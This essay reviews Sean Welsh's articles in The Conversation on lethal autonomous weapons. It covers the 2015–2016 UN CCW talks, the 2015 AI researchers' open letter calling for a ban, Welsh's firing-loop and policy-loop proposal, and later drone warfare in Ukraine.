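# Sean Welsh's articles on killer robots in The Conversation

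## Who Sean Welsh is, and his report on the April 2015 Geneva meeting

Sean Welsh is a philosopher and computer programmer who wrote a series of articles about lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) for The Conversation, a website where academics write about their subjects for general readers. The articles appeared between 2015 and 2017, while Welsh was doing a doctorate in robot ethics at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. LAWS, which the press calls "killer robots", are weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. States have discussed them at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014 and disagree about the exact definition.

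According to Routledge's author biography for *Ethics and Security Automata* (2018), Welsh took a philosophy degree at the University of New South Wales, worked in software for British Telecommunications, Telstra and Fitch Ratings, among others, and briefly advised Warren Entsch, an Australian member of parliament. He taught himself to program. In the Quillette interview *Robot Ethics and Colonial Legacies with Sean Welsh* (2025), he recalled teaching English and running a backpackers' hostel before he drifted into web development in 1995. He moved to Canterbury when his wife took a job leading the university's recovery from the earthquake, and began his doctorate there. He said its subject was Asimov's laws (the science-fiction rules that forbid robots to harm people), or how to get robots to make moral decisions. His thesis, *Exploratory moral code* (2019), sets out such decisions in deontic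 logic (the logic of obligation and permission), combined with a ranking of goods into tiers.

Someone who spends years turning moral rules into code will tend to treat whether a weapon can comply with the law of war as an open engineering problem. Many of the people Welsh wrote about thought the question was settled or irrelevant.

At least five of his articles in The Conversation concern autonomous weapons:

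- 24 April 2015, *Battle lines drawn around the legality of 'killer robots'*. After a week of UN talks, Welsh argued that states still lacked the definitions they would need for a treaty, and that British opposition might block one.
- 3 August 2015, *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots, they should engage them*. Researchers had signed an open letter calling for a ban; Welsh wanted them to stay involved in the work.
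- January 2016, *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars*. Following a debate at the World Economic Forum, he proposed a ban on machines that make their own targeting rules.
- April 2016, *World split on how to regulate killer robots*. He reported on the next round of UN talks and found some common ground beneath the disagreement.
- 13 November 2017, *Three ways robots can save lives in war*. In the month when a formal UN expert group first met, he argued that military robots can make attacks more precise and spare civilians.

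### The treaty, the Campaign and the legal terms

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts or bans particular weapons through separate protocols. It had five protocols in 2015. One of them, from 1995, bans blinding lasers. Advocates of a ban on LAWS like to cite it because states agreed on it before such lasers were used on the battlefield. The parties to the CCW decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no party objects. In 2013 they agreed to begin yearly informal discussions of LAWS (Righetti et al., 2018). The meeting of 13–17 April 2015 was the second of these.

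Much of the pressure for the talks came from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations. According to the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium (2018), it started in April 2013 to seek a treaty against the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. The Campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, wrote a long account of the April meeting, *Report on Activities* (2015). Although Wareham was a party to the dispute, her account covers the sessions country by country and is a useful check on Welsh's much shorter one. The Campaign wanted the informal talks to become a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which would prepare a decision in late 2016 to negotiate a sixth protocol.

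Three terms recur throughout the delegates' statements. The first two come from international humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought. Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objects. A sentry robot, for example, must not fire on a farmer who approaches the fence with a spade. Proportionality is the duty not to attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military gain. Even a commander who is certain that a sniper is on the roof of an apartment block full of families may have no right to bring the building down.

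The newer phrase "meaningful human control" refers to how much say a human must have over a weapon's use of force. An operator who studies each target and approves each shot plainly has it. Suppose instead that an officer draws a box on a map, orders the machine to destroy any tank that enters it in the next six hours, and walks away. The delegates in Geneva could not agree on whether the officer still has control in cases like this.

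### What Welsh reported from Geneva

Welsh gave most weight to the British delegation, which held that existing humanitarian law is sufficient to regulate LAWS. On Welsh's account, the delegation also thought that programming might in future be an acceptable form of meaningful human control, that nobody should ban research into this in advance, and that the resulting weapons might even reduce civilian casualties. The idea behind treating programming as control is that if people write the rules by which a machine picks its targets, and the machine follows them faithfully, then people have exercised control, but earlier than usual and over many attacks at once.

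Some lawyers supported this view. William Boothby, a retired British air commodore, and Eric Talbot Jensen told the meeting that existing law could cope. They pointed to Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review whether new weapons are lawful. An observer for The New Atlantis noted that a handful of American law professors had been among the first serious public advocates of autonomous weapons. Kathleen Lawand of the International Committee of the Red Cross answered that there were too many issues to leave to national reviews alone, since states might apply the law inconsistently.

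The British position looks odder in Wareham's record than in Welsh's article. The delegation said that LAWS "do not exist and may never exist" and that Britain had no intention of developing them. It read out ten questions that targeting staff work through before an attack, and said that a machine able to answer them would need programming beyond anything then envisaged. Britain still left open the legal possibility of LAWS. Its doubts about the technology do not contradict that position, but they weaken it. If targeting rests on human judgement that no foreseeable program can supply, then programming cannot be an adequate form of control over any foreseeable weapon. Welsh reported only the more hopeful part of the British position, and explained the policy by the national interest in Taranis, a stealth drone that BAE Systems was developing. That is plausible, but his only evidence was that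 the drone existed.

On the other side, Welsh named Cuba and Ecuador, which repeated their calls for a ban, and Pakistan and Palestine, which he described as ready to count drones as autonomous weapons and ban them immediately. Wareham also lists the Holy See, as well as Bolivia and Ghana, which, like Palestine, declared their support for the first time that week. Croatia, Ireland and Sri Lanka wanted a ban to remain an option. Cuba argued that letting a machine make life-and-death decisions is "completely unethical". China, which did not call for a ban, asked the lawyers who opposed one to explain its disadvantages.

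Denmark and the Czech Republic maintained that no LAWS existed yet. The contrast with the view Welsh ascribed to Pakistan and Palestine shows why he thought definitions would be critical. A human pilot selects the targets of an ordinary armed drone from a distance. A treaty that counted such drones as autonomous would ban weapons that armies use every week, while a treaty based on the Danish view would ban no existing weapons.

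The term "meaningful human control" had the same problem. The Israelis remarked that even those who used the phrase "had different understandings of its meaning", and Welsh quoted the two main ones. Some took it to mean human oversight of each attack as it happens, while others thought that limits set by a human beforehand might be enough. Welsh found it "perhaps a little disappointing" that basic terms were still so vague after two meetings. Wareham called the concept a point of convergence, since two-thirds of the states that spoke in the opening debate had mentioned meaningful human control or something like it. But France called the notion too vague, India said its doubts had deepened, and the United States preferred to talk of human judgement. The Campaign saw a duty to keep meaningful human control as equivalent to a ban, but for a state that accepts limits set in advance, the same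 duty would permit many weapons that the Campaign wanted to prohibit. Welsh's disappointment was more justified than Wareham's optimism, because agreement on a phrase that supports opposite treaties does little to help anyone draft one.

### The experts

Thirty invited speakers addressed the meeting, and Welsh picked out a few. Stuart Russell, a professor of artificial intelligence, said that machines had become "superhuman" at recognising faces and gaits, but stressed that this did not yet enable them to tell combatants from civilians. Identifying someone by their face does not settle whether it is lawful to shoot them, because that depends on what they are doing. A soldier who surrenders gains protection, and a civilian who takes up a rifle loses it.

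Russell also thought "can robots comply with international humanitarian law?" was the wrong question, and the consequences of an arms race mattered more. Compliance is judged for one weapon in one attack, so a weapon could comply every time and still make war more likely or spread to armed groups that don't care about the law. Other speakers listed both dangers. Russell's view directly challenged the British position, which concerned only legality.

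Welsh left out Russell's conclusion. According to Wareham, Russell told the delegates that a ban would not hold back beneficial uses of AI, and that the definition of autonomy was "straight-forward" and no obstacle to agreement. That contradicts the main theme of Welsh's article, and readers would have benefited from seeing both views. Russell added that AI researchers were about to take a position, which they did in the open letter of July 2015.

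The philosopher Patrick Lin argued that even if LAWS obeyed the law perfectly, killing by machine would violate human dignity, a right that may be more fundamental than the right to life. On this view, the killing is wrong because nobody has weighed the life that is taken. A sceptic can reply that a gunner who shells a map reference has not weighed any particular life either. The Greek delegate asked what the legal basis for a prohibition would be if such weapons could comply fully with humanitarian law. The delegate could think only of the Martens Clause, an old provision that protects people in war by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover, and doubted that it would suffice.

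Welsh also gave two sentences to a talk by Jason Millar (he wrote "Miller") on moral psychology and interface design. Morally irrelevant features of a situation can badly impair human judgement, so having a person at a screen does not guarantee a considered decision. This is one of the more awkward findings for those who would make human control the only test for autonomous weapons.

### Horowitz's polling

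If public conscience can carry legal weight, public opinion matters. At the meeting, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, presented polling that suggested opposition to LAWS among Indians and Americans was not always firm. Approval depended heavily on what the weapon was doing in the scenario the pollster described. Welsh reported this without giving percentages.

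Horowitz was responding to an earlier survey by another political scientist, Charli Carpenter. In 2013 Carpenter asked Americans about such weapons, randomly varying whether the question said "killer robots" or "fully autonomous weapons". Most were opposed, and opposition was high among people with military ties: 73 percent of those on active duty, 63 percent of veterans and 62 percent of military families. Carpenter (2016) recalled in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* that the undecided leaned towards precaution.

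In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Horowitz repeated a version of Carpenter's question and added scenarios. Opposition weakened in scenarios where autonomous weapons were more militarily useful than the alternatives. Carpenter criticised the study within weeks. Horowitz replied in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), calling Carpenter's survey "path-breaking" and the starting point for his own.

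Both results can be true, but people disagree about which one measures the public conscience. People who reject torture in general also waver when a pollster describes a ticking bomb, yet few would conclude that the public conscience permits torture. An answer to a bare question about an unfamiliar technology, however, may not be a settled conviction. Later polling has not resolved this. Human Rights Watch's *Poll Shows Strong Opposition to Killer Robots* (2019) reports that Ipsos surveyed 26 countries for the Campaign in December 2018, and that 61 percent of respondents opposed the use of LAWS while 22 percent supported it. Those figures concern use in general, so they don't settle Horowitz's point about context. His work shows only that a poll by itself is not enough to justify a ban.

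### Two forecasts

Welsh thought that British opposition might stop a protocol because Britain has a veto on the UN Security Council, but the Security Council does not vote on CCW protocols. Britain could block one because the CCW works by consensus, which gives every other party, Cuba included, the same power. Britain was also not the most likely to use that power, since Wareham records that only the United States and Israel explicitly kept open the option of acquiring fully autonomous weapons. Still, Welsh's warning was sound, and ten years later the parties were continuing to talk and had adopted no protocol. Supporters of a ban could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as others had done for anti-personnel landmines in 1997, but it would not bind the states that stayed away.

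He also made a bolder forecast, that there would sooner or later be a trial dogfight between Taranis and the F-35, a piloted American stealth fighter. He said it would be the air force's equivalent of the match in which the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. He wrote that most analysts, none of whom he named, expected air war to become "unsurvivable" for human pilots in the long run. At the time this was a long way off. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* notes that month's feat, when an experimental US Navy drone, the X-47B, refuelled autonomously in the air.

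The contest came sooner than a sceptic might have expected, though with different aircraft. In August 2020 an AI program beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times out of five in a simulator, in a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The program had exact data on its opponent's position, which no pilot has in combat. In 2023 DARPA and the US Air Force flew an AI-controlled F-16 against a piloted one in real flight, with safety pilots on board, and did not announce a winner. Welsh was right about the trial. He also wrote that the F-35 was "widely said to be the last manned fighter the US will develop", but in March 2025 the United States chose Boeing to build another, the F-47.

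The trials make Welsh's prediction that the sky will become unsurvivable for pilots more credible than it was in 2015, but they don't confirm it. They tested close dogfights, which are a small part of air combat. Unlike chess, where both players see the whole board, air combat depends on who detects whom first, on long-range missiles and on jamming.

Several other sites republished the article, since The Conversation allows this free of charge. Phys.org and Live Science carried it, and a South African site ran it under a new headline, *Killer robots in the cross hairs of international law*. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank that had spoken at the meeting, posted it on the day it came out. Nobody seems to have published a reply to it.

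## The August 2015 argument over whether AI researchers should help build weapons

The statement Russell had promised the delegates, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), appeared on 28 July 2015 at the opening of an AI conference in Buenos Aires. It is only four paragraphs long. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, hosted the letter and checked the signatures. More than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed by the first day. The Campaign, under its shorter name Stop Killer Robots (2015), lists notable signatories including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Russell and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind.

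The signatories were concerned with weapons that "select and engage targets without human intervention", such as an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who match a description. They excluded cruise missiles, and drones whose human pilots choose every target. They thought autonomous weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades", and argued mainly from cost. Unlike nuclear bombs, these weapons don't require materials that are expensive and hard to get. They argued that if one major power pushed ahead, others could therefore follow and mass-produce the weapons, and sooner or later terrorists, dictators and warlords would buy them on the black market. The signatories called them "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", after the cheap Soviet rifle, and thought they would be ideal for assassinations and for killing members of a particular ethnic group.

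They also worried about damage to their field. They wrote that, just as most chemists don't want to build chemical weapons, most AI researchers don't want to build AI weapons or to see others "tarnish" the field by doing so, because a public backlash could deprive society of AI's benefits. The letter ends by calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

Like Russell's warning in April, this argument does not depend on robots making mistakes.

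Toby Walsh, an Australian professor of AI who helped publish the letter, presented it the same day in The Conversation's *Open letter*. He acknowledged that the technology would still exist under a ban, since a few lines of code could turn a self-driving car into a weapon, and that terrorists would ignore the treaty. But he argued that arms manufacturers would stop selling such weapons, just as they don't sell blinding lasers, so terrorists would have to build their own.

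### Why Welsh did not sign

Welsh published his reply on 3 August, when more than 2,400 researchers had signed. He first discussed the word "offensive". He guessed that the Campaign had "done the numbers" and realised that NATO, Israel, Japan and others would never give up defensive systems such as Patriot and Phalanx, which shoot down incoming missiles and had cost them billions.

Monika Chansoria noticed the same exemption later that year in *Autonomous weapons, civilian safety, and regulation versus prohibition*, a debate in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. She pointed out that it also covered Germany's Mantis gun and Israel's Iron Dome. The exemption has a more principled defence than Welsh allowed. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a later essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Russell explained that antimissile systems are autonomous but not lethal, because they aim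 at missiles, not people.

That distinction works better than the letter's, since a sentry gun on a border is defensive but still shoots people. But it would be hard to enforce. Tom Simpson, an Oxford philosopher and former Royal Marine, argued that an army attacked by a swarm of small drones will need a swarm of its own, and that whether the software looks for machines or people is "a matter of detail" (*Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?*).

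Welsh's second objection was that if military work tarnishes a field, AI was "born tarnished", because Alan Turing founded it while breaking codes for British intelligence. He added that the internet's protocols came from nuclear command and control, and that armies had supported or inspired well-known work in psychology by Martin Seligman and Daniel Kahneman. In his view, the AI arms race began in the 1940s and never stopped, and civilians have benefited from it.

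He then listed six concerns that he thought the letter had left out:

- Robots cannot tell friends, enemies and civilians apart.
- Robots cannot judge proportionality, for example whether killing an important terrorist is worth risking the lives of children.
- Nobody can hold a robot responsible for what it does, which leaves an "accountability gap".
- Robots make war cheaper to enter and therefore more likely.
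- Robots will hasten the decline of martial valour that remotely piloted aircraft began.
- Robots should not make the decision to kill people.

The letter's signatories mentioned the fourth, that replacing soldiers with machines could lower "the threshold for going to battle". They left out the other five, or at most hinted at them in the phrase "meaningful human control".

Welsh said he did not sign because he thought AI and robotics researchers were "perfectly placed" to tackle all six. He told them to start with the Australian Defence Force's manual on the law of armed conflict, which also covers duties such as protecting cultural property. He said they should find out which of a soldier's functions a machine could perform, study the risks of automation and the failures of human control, and work out how to represent moral and legal rules in software. Governments could then base policy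 on experimental data.

This was close to a description of his own doctorate. Oddly, Welsh wrote that if researchers prove that a machine cannot process such rules, they should "design a better machine that can do it". He did ask them to compare robots with humans, but researchers who respond to a negative result by designing another machine will struggle to conclude that nobody should build the weapon.

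### Turing, the internet and the treaties

Welsh wrote that Turing "built his celebrated machine for military ends", and linked the sentence to a page about Colossus, the electronic computer that Britain's codebreakers at Bletchley Park used against German high-command messages. But Turing did not design Colossus. Copeland (2004), in *Colossus: Its Origins and Originators*, credits it to the Post Office engineer Thomas Flowers, who told Copeland that Turing "made no contribution". During the war, Turing worked out the logical design of the Bombe, an electromechanical device for breaking the Enigma cipher. The Turing machine is a mathematical idea he published in 1936, before the war. Copeland also writes that Turing pioneered artificial intelligence at Bletchley Park, so Welsh was right about where the field began.

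His claim about TCP/IP, the rules by which computers exchange data over the internet, is weaker. *Brief History of the Internet* (Leiner, Cerf and colleagues, 1997), written by people who built much of the network, calls it a "false rumor" that ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, had anything to do with surviving nuclear war, and traces the rumour to a separate study of secure military telephony. A major motive for both networks was to let people share expensive computers at a distance. However, DARPA paid for TCP/IP, an early version had to work over radio links that an enemy might jam, and later work aimed to keep the internet running after the loss of large parts of it. The protocols therefore had a military sponsor and some military requirements, which is enough for Welsh's purpose.

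The signatories feared a backlash against AI if the public came to associate it with killing machines. Even with the facts corrected, the history of codebreaking, computer networks and army-funded psychology is poor evidence against that fear, because none of them is a weapon. The signatories also had not told researchers to avoid all military work. They wrote that AI could make battlefields safer without "new tools for killing people", and Russell later wrote that scientists owe some help to the soldiers who risk their lives for them.

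Welsh preferred the Australian manual to the American ones because, he said, Australia had signed the Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions and the CCW, while the United States had not. In fact, both countries signed the CCW on 8 April 1982, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, and the United States ratified it in 1995. The United States also signed both Additional Protocols of 1977, but it is not a party to either, according to the US Department of Defense's *Treaties Table of Contents*. A draft announcement from the Office of the Secretary of Defense (1986) records the president's decision not to ratify the first and to send the second to the Senate.

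Welsh would have been right if he had written "ratified" and left out the CCW. His choice of manual still makes sense, because the first protocol binds Australia and contains the fullest written rules on distinction and proportionality.

### What research could settle

Of these concerns, distinction suits Welsh's programme best, although it is harder than it seems. In the Bulletin debate, one participant quoted Russell's remark that "combatant" is "not a visual category". Still, researchers can measure how often a machine mistakes a civilian for a fighter and compare that rate with soldiers'. They can also make some progress on proportionality. A programmer can write a rule that weighs expected civilian deaths against the value of a target, but someone must first decide how many deaths a target is worth, which the law does not specify.

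The other four concerns are harder to solve. Good records of what a machine did would help investigators, but a court would still have to decide which human to punish. Russell reports that supporters of the weapons see no gap in accountability, because existing law already covers criminal intent and criminal negligence by whoever launches the attack. Programming cannot restore the valour of a soldier who is no longer at risk. Better robots could make it even easier to go to war, because a government that expects few deaths on any side has less reason to hold back.

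Greater accuracy does not answer the remaining objection, that a machine should never decide to kill, because a more accurate machine still decides. Scholars still dispute this. In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) argues that bias, emotion and physical limits "profoundly distort" human decisions in combat. His critics Schwarz and Renic (2025) reply in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* that they know of no opponent of the weapons who relies on humans in war being mostly good. If they are right, experiments on the failings of soldiers would not answer the objection.

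Welsh's research could, however, use experiments to show how many lives might be lost by following the principle, though people would still have to decide whether to follow it. Suppose the experiments showed that a machine would kill half as many civilians as a platoon in the same street. Anyone who insisted on the platoon would then have to explain to the families of the additional dead why it mattered that a human had made the mistake. Some people would accept that burden, and many already accept similar ones, for instance by refusing to torture prisoners even when it might save lives.

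His reply is weakest on the letter's main subject, the arms race. He quoted the passage about Kalashnikovs and replied only that the arms race had been going on since the 1940s. But a long-running race in military computing doesn't justify starting another in cheap robots that hunt people. He also accused supporters of the ban of relying on what Kahneman calls "fast", intuitive thinking. That may be a fair criticism of someone who recoils at the thought of a killer robot, but the letter's forecast about production costs and black markets was a deliberate argument and deserved a careful reply.

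Making a weapon more ethical does not stop it spreading. A warlord who captures or copies a drone can delete the software that makes it hold fire. Some of the research could also help him, since software that can tell a soldier from a civilian is a step towards software that can pick out people by age, sex or ethnicity. Russell imagines a swarm programmed to kill every male between 12 and 60 in a city. He now thinks both sides paid too much attention to accuracy, because a weapon that is more precise in each attack can still kill more civilians if more people use it, more often and for worse ends.

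Welsh could have made the better argument that the weapons will exist whatever researchers do. He did not make it himself, but his sentence about making weapons more ethical links to an article by the technology journalist Evan Ackerman, who did. Gizmodo reported that week that Ackerman thought nobody could prevent armed robots from existing, so the task was to make them ethical. *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots* (Hamacher, 2015), a notice on the website Robohub, summarises Welsh in the same way and says he rejected an "ineffectual ban", although he had not called it that.

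The argument has some force. Paulo Santos, a researcher who signed the letter as a pacifist, told the Bulletin's readers that any robotics laboratory could build a crude autonomous gun within weeks, and that a ban would only drive the work underground. He wanted strict, case-by-case regulation. His objection gives reason to doubt that a ban would work completely, as Walsh had already conceded, but it does not show that researchers should help with the better models.

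There were also compromises between a total ban and no ban. Russell describes a meeting in late 2019 where supporters and opponents considered setting a minimum weight and explosive charge for autonomous weapons. This would have outlawed swarms of tiny drones but let the major powers keep their submarines, tanks and aircraft. It would have directly addressed the danger of cheap weapons, and researchers like Welsh could have kept working on larger ones. Russell worried that it would concede the principle that machines may decide whom to kill.

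### Galliott and Walsh

Four days before Welsh's article, another philosopher, Jai Galliott, attacked the letter much more fiercely. In *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them*, Galliott (2015) called it "misguided and perhaps even reckless". He had once supported the Campaign and explained why he had changed his mind. He argued that no robot really kills without human intervention, since people program it and commanders send it out; that navies already use automatic guns that nobody objects to; that people really fear thinking robots, which will never exist; and that UN bans are "virtually useless". Despite the title, he ended by asking for "more effective and practical regulation".

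Walsh (2015) answered these points on 14 August in *We should not dismiss the dangers of 'killer robots' so quickly*. He replied to the first that a sentry robot on the South Korean border had an automatic mode in which it would kill without human intervention. He said the letter exempted automatic naval guns because they were defensive, and that it had nothing to do with thinking robots. He answered the point about bans by noting that 46 million anti-personnel mines had been destroyed since the treaty against them.

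Walsh had the stronger argument about thinking robots, because they were never the issue. His Korean example is weaker, because a robot that guards a border is a defensive weapon, which his own letter would arguably have permitted. He also overstated the support for a ban. His list of supporters included the International Committee of the Red Cross, which did not recommend a prohibition until 2021, and "for the time being" the US Department of Defense, although the United States had explicitly kept its options open in Geneva that April.

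Walsh named Galliott throughout and did not mention Welsh, and nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Welsh's article. But Walsh also insisted in The Conversation that anyone who rejects arms control must say where the arms race will end instead, and this demand applies to both Galliott and Welsh. Galliott thought existing law would be enough. Welsh took the objections to autonomous weapons far more seriously, but he also offered no endpoint and put off the question of policy until the research was done.

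### The arms race since 2015

The signatories were right about how soon the weapons would be feasible. Russell recalls that Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel Peace Prize winners were then saying the weapons were 20 to 30 years away, while his colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops". By 2020 a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, was in use in Libya. UN investigators later reported that such weapons had "hunted down" retreating fighters, though they did not establish that a drone had killed anyone without an operator.

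The clearest claim of such a killing comes from Ukraine. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published in August 2026 by the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, retells an account that the drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy gave to New Scientist. He said that two years earlier, ten quadcopters had flown towards Russian positions near Bakhmut with no video link and no operator, programmed to attack whatever they found. People later flew in other drones and found that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. His account is the only public evidence. Ukraine's current rules forbid fully autonomous operation and require a human to verify the target.

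A more limited kind of autonomy has become routine. An operator picks a target, and the drone follows and strikes it on its own, even if jamming cuts the radio link. *Ukrajina standardizuje autonomní útok. Pilot už nevede dron k cíli* (2026), an article on the Czech news site První zprávy, describes tests of such systems that Brave1, Ukraine's state-backed defence technology cluster, ran with the defence ministry. Drones from seven manufacturers had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving target from more than 500 metres away and finish the attack without the pilot. Six passed, and Brave1 recommended them for purchase. Brave1 also reported that hits with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year.

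The operator still decides when to switch on the autonomous mode, but may have less information than the machine. One person quoted in Martyshchenko's report for Radio Svoboda praised the software because it can detect a target a kilometre away that the operator cannot see.

Russia is developing similar drones. McAuliffe (2026) judges in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that a battlefield of fully autonomous drones has not yet arrived, but that hundreds or thousands could plausibly be operating within a few years. The race the signatories predicted is therefore under way. Their worst predictions have not come true so far, since nobody has publicly documented a warlord or terrorist group using autonomous weapons to kill an ethnic minority. Simpson's forecast has also held up. Ukraine now sends interceptor drones against attacking drones, and UNITED24 Media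 credits the interceptors with nearly 30 percent of Ukraine's aerial kills.

It is much less clear that a ban would have prevented any of this. The signatories expected a major power to start the race by pushing ahead. In Ukraine, Russian jamming gave a smaller country under invasion an urgent practical reason to let drones finish their attacks on their own. The threat from Russia also led Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states to decide in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty, one of Walsh's own precedents.

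Welsh's advice has fared no better. Many engineers have worked on battlefield robots, but the Brave1 tests, as reported, measured whether a drone could hit a moving target, not whether it would hold fire if the target turned out to be an ambulance. An army at war pays first for weapons that hit, and few are paying for the research into moral restraint that Welsh hoped for.

The large AI companies have also moved towards Welsh's position, for their own reasons. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025, and Hassabis, who had signed the 2015 letter, co-wrote the blog post that accompanied the change. OpenAI had removed its general ban on military uses a year earlier. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up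 to $200 million each.

Working with the military did give one of these companies a chance to set limits. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons, saying the models were not reliable enough. The government told its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. A company that works with an army can refuse a particular use, but the refusal may have little effect on the army if a competitor is ready to take the company's place.

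## Two articles of 2016 on human control and on what states wanted

On 21 January 2016 the World Economic Forum and the magazine TIME held a panel in Davos on what would happen if robots went to war. Welsh wrote about it the following week in The Conversation. Stuart Russell described a swarm of tens of millions of small armed hexacopters, piloted by AI, that would kill the men of a city. He thought it could be developed in 18 to 24 months with funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project. One person could then release a million of them, and the people below would have almost no defence.

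Sir Roger Carr, the chairman of BAE Systems, called this vision "extreme", but he also said there must be an "umbilical cord" between the human and the machine, and that the human must answer for what the machine does. He said autonomous weapons would have "no sense of emotion or mercy", and that it would be a bad idea to build machines that decided whom, how and where to fight. This was stricter than the position of the British government, which had been willing in Geneva to treat programming as a form of control. Carr added, however, that his job was to build what governments specify, so whether the weapons stayed under human control would depend on what those governments wanted.

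Angela Kane, formerly the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, described progress in the CCW talks as "glacial".

### The firing loop and the policy loop

People usually classify these weapons by what a human does at the moment of firing. With a human in the loop, someone must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks unless someone stops it. With a human off the loop, it attacks without approval and nobody can stop it. Welsh used the term "firing loop" for the sequence in which a weapon selects and attacks a target under rules it already has.

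He argued that it leaves out an earlier step, in which someone decides what the rules are. An air-defence missile, for example, might have the rule that anything flying fast towards the battery without a friendly signal is a target. Welsh called the making of such rules the policy loop, and pointed out that a machine could in principle take that over too, by working out for itself who counts as an enemy. His examples fit into the two loops as follows:

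| Weapon | Firing loop | Policy loop |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely controlled drone | A human selects the target and fires | Humans make the rules |
| Patriot, which shoots down missiles and aircraft | In the loop: it selects a target, and a human confirms | Humans make the rules |
| Phalanx, a ship's gun against incoming missiles | On the loop: it fires unless a human aborts | Humans make the rules |
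| Naval mine | Off the loop | Humans make the rules |
| Skynet, the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films | Off the loop | Off the loop |

The last two rows show the advantage of the second distinction most clearly. The usual classification absurdly treats a mine and Skynet as the same kind of weapon, even though the mine follows one fixed rule that people gave it and Skynet chose its own enemies. Human control of the rules does not make them good, since a mine set to explode under any large hull will also explode under a ferry.

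Some of the entries are less clear-cut than they look. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second covers its last two kilometres in about seven seconds, so the sailor with the abort button on a Phalanx has little time to think. Welsh described Patriot as an "in the loop" weapon, but it also has an automatic mode. The Dutch government, which owned Patriots and Goalkeeper, a naval gun similar to Phalanx, told the lower house of its parliament in written replies a few months later that both could operate "very autonomously" in some scenarios, under their operators' supervision (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg*, 2016).

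Patriot batteries had also shot down friendly aircraft in both modes. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, and the operators, who had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification and fired. Ten days later another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. By later accounts, an officer had ordered the crew to ready the launchers while the system was in automatic mode, and it fired without a further command. A Pentagon advisory panel concluded in 2005 that the army had trained operators to trust the software.

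The Tornado case is more troubling for anyone who hopes to solve the problem by keeping a human in the loop, because a human was in the loop and had only the machine's mistaken label to go on.

Taranis, BAE's experimental stealth drone, had a remote pilot, but Welsh thought it could plausibly become an "off the loop" weapon if the British government asked for one. He also asked what the drone would do if its satellite link, Carr's umbilical cord, failed in combat. He wondered whether it would circle and wait or fly home, and what it would do if someone attacked it.

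Each option has a drawback. A drone that circles over enemy territory is easy to shoot down, and one that flies home can be defeated with a jammer. A drone that continues its attack has moved from "in the loop" to "off the loop" in mid-flight. Taranis never entered service, but Ukraine's drone makers later chose to let their drones continue the attack. The loops therefore describe how a weapon is operating at a given moment, and a treaty that sorted weapons into three fixed classes would misclassify many of them. The policy loop is less affected by a lost signal, because people can decide in advance what the drone should do without them.

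### Welsh's proposal

Welsh ended by recommending that humans should ideally be in both the policy loop and the firing loop where the pace of battle permits. He also recommended that taking humans out of the policy loop should be "comprehensively and pre-emptively banned".

Only the part about the policy loop is a prohibition. He accepted that some weapons, such as naval and anti-tank mines, would have humans off the firing loop, and that others, such as Phalanx, have to fire too quickly for a human to approve each shot. He did not say who would judge whether the pace of battle permits a human to take part, so an army that expects its enemy to automate can always say that the pace is too fast.

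The ban also would not have stopped the swarm that opens Welsh's article. Whoever orders ten million hexacopters to kill the men of a city has personally written the targeting rule, so a human is in the policy loop. Welsh answered that developing such a swarm to kill civilians is already a war crime. Using it that way certainly would be, but a government could lawfully buy the same hexacopters to attack soldiers and change the rule later. Russell worried about how many people one person could kill, which does not depend on who wrote the rule.

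The proposal works better against the danger Carr described, a machine that devises its own targeting rules, but the way engineers now build weapons causes a problem even there. Suppose that officers write the rule "attack any tank inside this area before noon". The drone recognises tanks with a neural network, a program that engineers trained on thousands of labelled pictures. Nobody wrote a definition of a tank for the network, and nobody can read one out of its millions of numbers. If most of the tanks in the pictures stood in open fields with their guns raised, the network may have learned to react to something about fields and long straight objects, and the drone could attack a tractor towing a pipe.

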